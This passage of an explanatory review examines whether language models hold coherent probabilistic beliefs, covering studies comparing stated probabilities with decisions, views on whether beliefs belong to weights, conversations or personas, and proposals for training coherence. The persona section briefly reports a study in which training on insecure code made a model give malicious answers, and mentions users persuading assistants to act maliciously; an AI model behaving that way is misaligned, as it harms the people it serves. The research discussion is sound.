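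Without these restrictions, the formula could be flexible enough to encode any set of 16 answers in one number. Smolin and Wilder estimated α, β and the other settings on some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

The main measure of success was concordance. Take all pairs of patients in which a model recommends screening for one and not the other. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the predictions rank the patient recommended for screening higher, and guessing gives 0.5. It was about 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for weaker ones. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions.

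A formula might describe only a model's answers to the kinds of prompt it was fitted to, so Smolin and Wilder also tested it on types of prompt and domains left out of the fitting. For example, they fitted it to threshold and bet prompts in two domains, then used it to predict decisions on cost prompts in the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones.

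A single written probability was nearly as informative as all the other answers together. For the best models, it retained over 90% of the predictive performance above guessing. For example, if all the answers gave a concordance of 0.95, retaining 90% would mean a concordance of about 0.91 from the written probability alone.

Weaker models' answers depended on how a prompt presented the decision, even when the rules were equivalent. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice under another rule. For example, a model might recommend screening a patient when z is 0.40 but refuse the two-to-one bet on the disease. Those answers contradict each other if the model only maximizes expected value, but the same z can explain both if the model's threshold is 0.33 for screening and 0.50 for betting. Smolin and Wilder note that caution about bets could make such a difference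 reasonable. These effects of presentation were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose thresholds were closest to those in the instructions.

This supports the noisy-report hypothesis over a version of the construction hypothesis in which every change of format produces an unrelated answer. A model could still be constructing its risk estimate afresh each time, because all 16 prompts about a patient contain the same facts. Interpretationists, who think beliefs are whatever best predicts behaviour, may regard the difference between the two hypotheses as unimportant, but a representationalist would still want to find a lasting state inside the model.

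### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

Wilder is an author of both studies, which test different claims. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* tests whether one written number is the complete belief behind a decision. Smolin and Wilder test whether some hidden number, which the written one reflects imperfectly, can explain many decisions. A hidden number could do so even if the written number is not the complete belief, so the results are easier to reconcile than the studies' headlines suggest.

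Suppose a model has accurate credences of 0.20 for half of a group of patients and 0.40 for the other half. Its reports are noisy, so it sometimes writes 0.30 for patients in either half. In a separate session, it diagnoses a patient if its credence exceeds 0.30. Among the patients for whom it wrote 0.30, the illness rate will be 40% for those it diagnoses and 20% for the rest, the same result as in the failed test above. This happens even though each decision follows from a single credence, because the written 0.30 doesn't show whether that credence was 0.20 or 0.40.

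Noise of this size is realistic, since answers to the same probability prompt in the medical tasks had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 across repetitions. Repeating the test with the average of a patient's five answers would show how much of the violation comes from this noise. Any remaining violation would mean that the model's decisions use information that does not reach its reports at all.

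Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using their inferred number, z, instead of the written one. Among cases with the same z, they measured how strongly decisions were still related to the truth, then divided the result by the overall frequency of the event. The average was below 5% for highly capable models. This scale is stricter than the reduction in squared error. If half the patients receive a diagnosis and 30% of all patients are ill, a 20-point gap in illness rates between diagnosed and undiagnosed patients counts as 17% on this scale, and a 6-point gap counts as 5%.

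However, their z has an advantage over a written probability. They inferred it from all 16 answers, including the decision under test, so that decision has less information to add. Inferring z from the other 15 answers would make the comparison fairer. The two studies also used different models and patients, so some of the improvement may come from newer models.

The figure of over 90% for a single written probability doesn't contradict the medical results either, because it measures how well that probability predicts the model's other answers. A stated probability could predict nearly all of a model's decisions, and the few it failed to predict could still be mostly correct. Those decisions would then be evidence about who is ill, which the first study would detect.

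Pal and colleagues' study still shows the clearest conflict between the probabilities models state and the bets they make, but it used older models and a harder task than Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues' models had to choose a side and a stake after seeing a market price, while Smolin and Wilder's only had to accept or decline a bet with fixed terms. Testing GPT-5.6 Terra on the market task would show whether the conflict disappeared because the models improved or because the bets were simpler.

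### Consistent decisions about one event

Smolin and Wilder vary the task but ask about only one event in each case, so their results can't show whether a model's beliefs about related events are coherent.

A model could act consistently on each probability it states even if the probabilities contradict one another, as one of the Werewolf games shows. Two of the eight players are werewolves. The model sees the game from the position of Alex, who is not a werewolf, after the death of Kai, who was not one either. Both werewolves must be among the other six players, so the six probabilities of being a werewolf should add up to 2. The prompts ask only about Jamie, one of the six. A model could give Jamie a probability of 0.5 and make every decision about Jamie accordingly. It could do the same for each of the other five players, although the six probabilities would then add up to 3.

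The medical study in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* also compared each direct probability of illness with an average over the possible values of some further fact about the patient. The two should be equal under the law of total probability. The models usually showed much larger discrepancies than a conventional statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. These results suggest that a model can act on its probability for one event even if its probabilities for several events, as in the stock forecasts described earlier, could not all come from one distribution.

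### Does the belief belong to the weights or to one conversation?

Even if one number explains a model's answers about a patient, it may still be unclear whether that number is the belief of the model or of a single instance of it. Two instances share the same weights, but their contexts may contain different reasoning, so they could hold different beliefs about the same patient.

Smolin and Wilder tested this by branching. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each case without asking for a number, and saved five separate pieces of reasoning per case. They then placed each piece in the context five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases in each domain, this gave 750 answers per model and domain.

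About half of the variance in the answers about a case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. For example, suppose the answers average 0.20 after one piece of reasoning and 0.40 after another, with a standard deviation of 0.10 around each average. The variance between the averages and the variance around them are both 0.01, so the reasoning accounts for half of the total.

This figure leaves out differences between patients, which the weights may lead every instance to judge similarly. Smolin and Wilder therefore also inferred z from answers that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict answers that followed another. These predictions were usually still better than guessing, but they generally improved, sometimes substantially, when z came from answers that followed the same reasoning. The weights seem to create a general tendency to judge a case a certain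 way, and the reasoning then moves a particular instance's judgment up or down.

The reasoning adds no evidence about the patient, so an ideal reasoner would not reach different conclusions by chance. But people do, and they may have a more definite opinion after thinking a case through. If the saved reasoning in the branching test ends by calling disease "fairly unlikely", however, the later answers may agree only because they all convert those words into a number. Removing such verdicts from the saved text would show how much of the agreement depends on them.

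### Conversations, threads and personas

Philosophers approach the same problem by asking which parts of an AI system, if any, make up one mind. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several answers, each of which implies a different view of which outputs should agree.

| Proposed holder of beliefs | Two answers have the same holder if |
|---|---|
| Model | The same weights produced both |
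| Physical instance | The same hardware, running the model, produced both |
| Virtual instance | The same weights produced both within one conversation |
| Thread | Both belong to one continuing conversation, even if the system changed models |
| Persona within an instance | The same character gave both within one conversation |
| Persona of a model | The same weights produced both while playing the same character, even in different conversations |

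According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers prefers the thread as the answer to what a user is talking to. He thinks that whatever fills this role should process the conversation, persist through it, have fairly coherent beliefs and desires that match the ones it appears to have, and form a unified system. He rejects the model because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts. Physical instances don't fit either, because one conversation may move between data centres and one processor may handle many conversations at once.

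Chalmers's choice of the thread over the virtual instance matters when a company's system switches models during a conversation. Suppose the analyst gets a probability of 0.70 from a fast model, and a slower one answers her next question. On Chalmers's view, she is still talking to the same thing, so the second answer should be consistent with the first unless there is new evidence.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how transformers store information. As a model reads or writes each token, it computes vectors that its attention layers can use when processing later tokens. A different model can't use those vectors, so it has to read the transcript and compute its own. It would see "0.70" in the text but would not have the internal states that led the first model to write it.

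Beckmann and Butlin give the example of a model writing a rhyming couplet. Researchers found that Claude activated a representation of "rabbit" before starting the second line, which then ended in that word. If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it might plan a different ending. They infer that changing the model replaces the mind, if there is one. If the conversation only moves to another server, they think the virtual instance can survive, because the same weights rebuild nearly the same internal states.

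Jonathan Birch rejects all of the lasting candidates, arguing that the steps of a conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little to connect one mind over time. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored vectors carry much more than the transcript. In Llama 3 70B, they count 64,000 links from the previous 100 tokens to the next, each carrying 128 numbers. The plan to rhyme with "rabbit" suggests that some of this information can guide later output as an intention would, but the amount of information alone doesn't show that any of it is a belief.

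A single conversation may still contain conflicting characters, for example if a user persuades a helpful assistant to behave maliciously. Beckmann and Butlin therefore also consider personas, which they define as stable patterns of behaviour that people can interpret as characters with fairly coherent beliefs, values and traits, so not every role a model can play counts. Their evidence is that researchers can change a model's character across many subjects by adjusting its activations along certain directions. In one study they describe, training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to half of a set of unrelated questions.

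A model may represent different statements as true when it plays different characters, so its credences may depend on its persona. Beckmann and Butlin report a study by Lampinen and colleagues in which a direction separating claims the model represented as true from those it represented as false depended on the persona. A probe could then read 0.70 for a rate cut when the model plays a cautious economist and 0.40 when it plays a contrarian, and neither number would be the credence of the weights alone.

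Beckmann and Butlin consider the virtual instance and both kinds of persona the strongest candidates but do not choose between them. The choice affects how to interpret the Dutch books that Andrews and Sarkar found across 14 separate sessions. The model had the same role in every session, so if beliefs belong to a persona of the model, a single holder gave incoherent answers. If beliefs belong to virtual instances, each session had a different holder, and the Dutch books show only that these holders disagreed.

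An experimenter could test the persona views by extending Smolin and Wilder's method: give a model two characters and the same evidence, ask all 16 questions in separate sessions for each character, and infer z for each. If the decisions and the written probabilities shifted together between characters, each character would behave as if it had its own credence. If only the written probabilities shifted, the characters would differ in what they report but not in the belief that guides their decisions.

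## Can training produce one consistent set of probabilities?

If developers could train a model to answer from a single distribution in every conversation and role, it would matter less which conversation or role holds the belief. Ordinary training does not aim for this consistency, because log loss scores each text separately. The most developed proposal for a system that would aim for it is the Scientist AI Predictor, which LawZero is planning and Bengio and colleagues describe.

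### The Scientist AI Predictor

The Predictor would take a statement y and a context x, both in natural language, and return a number Q(y given x). Its target is a Bayesian posterior:

P_n(y given x) = P_0(y given x and D_n)

Here P_0 is a prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours models with short descriptions. D_n is a fixed dataset of n records. Once the designers have chosen both, each question has one correct answer, and the correct answers are coherent because they come from one distribution. They can still be poor forecasts if the prior is bad or the data are sparse. A different prior would give different but equally coherent answers.

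Most records would report that somebody said something. If a newspaper writes that the European Central Bank will cut its rate, the dataset would record that this newspaper made this claim on this date. The dataset would use plain factual sentences only for direct measurements, the results of computations, proven statements and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor has to estimate. Whenever a record reports a claim, the Predictor must include the claim's truth among the hidden factors it uses to explain the record.

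Suppose the Predictor gives a rate cut a probability of 0.5. It also estimates that the newspaper would predict a cut 90% of the time if one were coming and 30% of the time if not.

| Statement | Before the article appears | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper predicts a cut | 0.60 | 1 |
| The bank will cut its rate | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Ordinary pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, as in the first row. Bengio and colleagues expect their system to also learn the second kind of probability, because one fact about the bank can explain many reports by different authors in different languages, which is simpler than explaining each report separately.

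The Predictor could answer a question directly, in a single pass through the network, or indirectly, using relevant hidden statements proposed by a second trained component called the Explainer. In the indirect method, the Predictor gives each statement a probability, randomly draws truth values using those probabilities, and averages its answers over the draws. Suppose the Explainer proposes "the bank expects inflation to fall below its target". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.6, and gives a rate cut a probability of 0.85 if the statement is true and 0.45 if it is false. The average is 0.69, and an estimate from 20 draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.04. Potash's test compares these two kinds of answer in existing models.

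If the direct answer were 0.76, at least one of these numbers would have to change, and training would penalize the mismatch. But a penalty on inconsistency doesn't identify which number is wrong, because lowering the direct answer to 0.69 would remove the mismatch, and so would raising 0.85 to 0.97. The training objective, J, therefore also has to measure agreement with the prior and the data. Bengio and colleagues define J as a function that is never negative and is zero only if every answer equals the posterior.

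### What is proved, assumed and tested

One of the paper's proofs shows that unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare with enough training. With a tolerance of 10%, confidence is unjustified when the Predictor gives a question a probability above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.90, or the equivalent near zero. Any such failure requires a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior. The proof is short because the paper assumes that gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among the questions people ask, and most of the difficulty is in that assumption.

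A second result covers statements whose truth follows from the observed data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor's verdicts on these statements ("true", "false" or "unknown") approach those of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues point out that most statements are not of this kind.

They also assume that at least one causal model the system can express is correct, that the data are informative, and that nobody has selected the data to steer the system's effects. Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that the network will learn to use factual sentences to mean what people mean by them. It might instead learn to use "the bank will cut its rate" to mean "most commentators expect a cut". The paper gives informal arguments against this and recommends testing any implementation with paraphrases, translations, and pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a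 fact or about someone's claim.

The paper lists requirements for the step that turns raw text into records but does not give a complete algorithm for it. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on their objective could provide early evidence. They accept that a real Predictor will "never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution" over all its statements.

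Small networks can already approximate a posterior when their designers can simulate the prior. *The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained only on artificial datasets. To train a network to predict tosses of a coin of unknown bias, a designer would draw a bias at random, simulate eleven tosses, and train the network with log loss to predict the last toss from the first ten. If every bias is equally likely, the best estimate of the probability of heads after seven heads in ten tosses is 8/12, or 0.67. The network learns to give this answer without anyone programming Bayes' rule. One such network, TabPFN, predicts missing entries in tables of up to 10,000 rows. According to Müller and colleagues, it does better in five seconds than the methods they compared it with did after four hours of tuning.

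This works because the designer can generate unlimited examples with known outcomes. Nobody can do that for central bank decisions in all the worlds a prior allows. These networks also predict outcomes without describing the hidden process, while the Scientist AI Predictor would have to give probabilities for hidden facts.

### Training on a Bayesian's recommendations

Language models can also learn how to update by training on examples of good updating. In earlier work on "Bayesian teaching", Qiu and colleagues trained models to recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user prefers. The user has fixed weights for departure time, duration, number of stops and price, which the model doesn't know. An ideal Bayesian assistant starts with a distribution over these weights, updates it after each choice, and recommends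 the flight with the highest expected value.

Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to imitate this assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another to predict the user's true choices. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined both copies, mainly for Gemma 2 9B.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian assistant | Trained on true choices |
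|---|---|---|
| Same recommendation as the assistant | 84% | 69% |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Error of a probe reading the assistant's beliefs after four rounds (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The original model agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, which is about as often as guessing would. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained copy, as Bayes' rule requires. When the copy trained on the assistant got a recommendation wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice.

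The third row suggests that the training changed more than the model's final choices, since the probes recovered a distribution over the user's weights that the model never had to output. But the quality of this distribution did not predict how closely the model's choice probabilities matched the assistant's, so the probe results alone don't show that the model uses it. The training also covers one narrow task with a known correct posterior, so it does not show that the same model would be coherent about other subjects, such as interest rates.

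### Rewarding coherence directly

Andrews proposes a training signal that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A program would generate a set of related events, ask the model for their probabilities, calculate the arbitrage profit, and penalize the model in proportion. Zero profit means some probability distribution fits all the answers, so the penalty doesn't favour any particular opinion. Andrews does not test this by training a model, but cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding accurate forecasts also reduced incoherence.

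Dragonevskiy trained small models this way in a single-author preprint. The main experiments used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The penalty was the profit from betting on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. The illustrative answers below, about a true statement, show what such a penalty can't detect.

| Model | Statement | Its negation | Statement in another format | Sum of both profits | Squared error |
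|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Always undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Confidently wrong | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.01 |

Dragonevskiy found both undesirable ways of reaching zero. In one, every probability collapsed to 0.5, and in the other, the answers were extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. In the first experiment, two of four runs stopped tracking the truth even though the models also learned from facts with known answers.

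Dragonevskiy then added a squared-error term for statements of known truth, which would separate the last three rows of the table. This time eight of ten runs stayed stable. The typical profit from negations fell to 0.0015, compared with 0.28 for models trained only on facts, and the average profit across formats fell from 0.116 to 0.041. Accuracy on new facts was 85%, about the same as without the coherence penalty. Training with the squared-error term but without the coherence penalty did not improve agreement between formats, so the gain in agreement came from the penalty. The same settings were less reliable for models with 7 billion parameters, where one of four runs collapsed.

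Training may do more than repairing a model's answers afterwards, which is what Paleka and colleagues' program did. Dragonevskiy also tried repair, replacing the untrained model's answers with the nearest coherent ones. This raised accuracy on negation pairs from 53% to 61% but lowered it on paraphrases from 50% to 47%.

### A commercial model tested against the rules

Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, shows how coherent a system can be when its developer trains it for calibrated decisions. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave it 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked which of the three labels applied and, for each label, whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. They compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, run with its reasoning mode off.

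| Source of the probability | Average distance of P(label) + P(not label) from 1 | Pairs in which both or neither got more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 32 of 480 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | 57 of 480 |
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 200 of 480 |

Jev's advantage over Qwen's first-token probabilities remained when Li and colleagues compared only questions on which the two systems had similar confidence. But Jev is still incoherent, since random variation between repeats would explain a distance of only about 0.013.

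Jev gave single labels an average probability of 0.380 when the average must be one third, so the three labels summed to 1.14, the total in the audit that Kato cites. Its probabilities for the "one of the other two" questions were 0.043 too low on average, while those for the negated questions were almost right. A correction for each type of question would remove part of the incoherence, as the noisy-report hypothesis predicts. But the correction would have to vary with confidence, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation exceeded a total of 1 by an average of 0.13 when Jev was uncertain and only 0.01 when it was confident. Rescaling the three yes/no answers to sum to 1 also left them 0.096 away from the probabilities Jev gave when choosing among the labels.

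Asking all ten questions in one request did not change Jev's negation errors. Jev apparently doesn't adjust one answer to fit another, so its relative coherence probably comes from how it answers each question individually. Jev's developer has not published its architecture and describes the training only as reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions, so Li and colleagues can't say what produces the coherence.

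### Would a coherent model have beliefs?

Coherence training rewards a model for giving reports that agree with each other, which it could learn to do without having a belief. For example, it could learn to remove "not" from a question, estimate a probability for the remaining question, and subtract the result from 1. Its probabilities for a rate cut and for no rate cut would then always sum to 1, but its investment advice might come from a separate process that uses neither probability.

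A dogmatist who is certain that the bank will cut its rate can assign probability 1 to a cut and 0 to everything incompatible with it. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, and Bayes' rule will never reduce her certainty. Her case shows that coherence doesn't make a belief reasonable. It doesn't show that coherence can exist without belief, because she clearly has a belief and may stake her savings on it. A collapsed model with extreme, consistent answers would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition, although an interpretationist could attribute beliefs to it if it acted on those answers.

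The best reply to the first objection is that tricks like removing "not" work for only a few kinds of question. Twenty yes/no facts have about a million possible combinations, and every set of combinations is an event that someone could ask about. No network could memorize separate answers to so many questions. If it answered all of them coherently, it would probably have to calculate the answers from a shared representation of how likely the combinations are. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that a sentence with a hidden, unintended meaning would be hard to fit with all the evidence that bears on it.

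In practice, training checks far fewer questions. Suppose three events exclude one another and a model gives each a probability of 0.5. A check on any pair would find no error, because the two probabilities sum to 1, but all three sum to 1.5, more than the maximum of 1. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it efficiently for every large set of statements. Dragonevskiy concludes that any real system can be coherent only to a degree. The evidence that coherence spreads to untrained questions is limited. Training on negations and formats also improved answers to linked comparisons, such as whether A is higher than B, B than C, and A than C, but the average profit on these comparisons was only 0.0036 before training and fell to 0.0015.

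Even a shared representation might affect only what the model reports. An experimenter could test this by finding the activations that encode a 0.70 probability of a cut, changing them to encode 0.30, and seeing what else changes. In the example below, the model initially gives a half-point cut a probability of 0.07, a tenth of the probability of any cut. The last row shows a decision that the coherence training never rewarded.

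| Question or decision | Before the edit | Shared value guides reports and decisions | Shared value guides only reports | Separate value for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cut | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Probability of no cut | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Probability of a half-point cut | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Buy a €1 ticket on a cut for €0.50? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

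If the model still bought the ticket after the edit, that would be weaker evidence than if it stopped, because the edit might have missed a second copy of the value in the network.

The Explainer's design would settle part of this. Changing the probability of a hidden statement has to change the averaged answer, because the average includes that probability. The direct answer might not change, though. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network could hold beliefs it can't express in words.

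Tsvilodub and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. They inserted a chosen belief about the user's preferences into the copy trained on the Bayesian assistant, and its recommendations partly changed to match. No single layer or token accounted for the whole effect. When they moved this first copy's beliefs into the copy trained on true choices, the second copy's recommendations also became closer to the assistant's, though not as close as the first copy's. This is evidence that training can produce a belief that a model uses. However, both copies had been trained to recommend flights, so the experiment can't show whether such a belief would also guide a decision that the training didn't cover.
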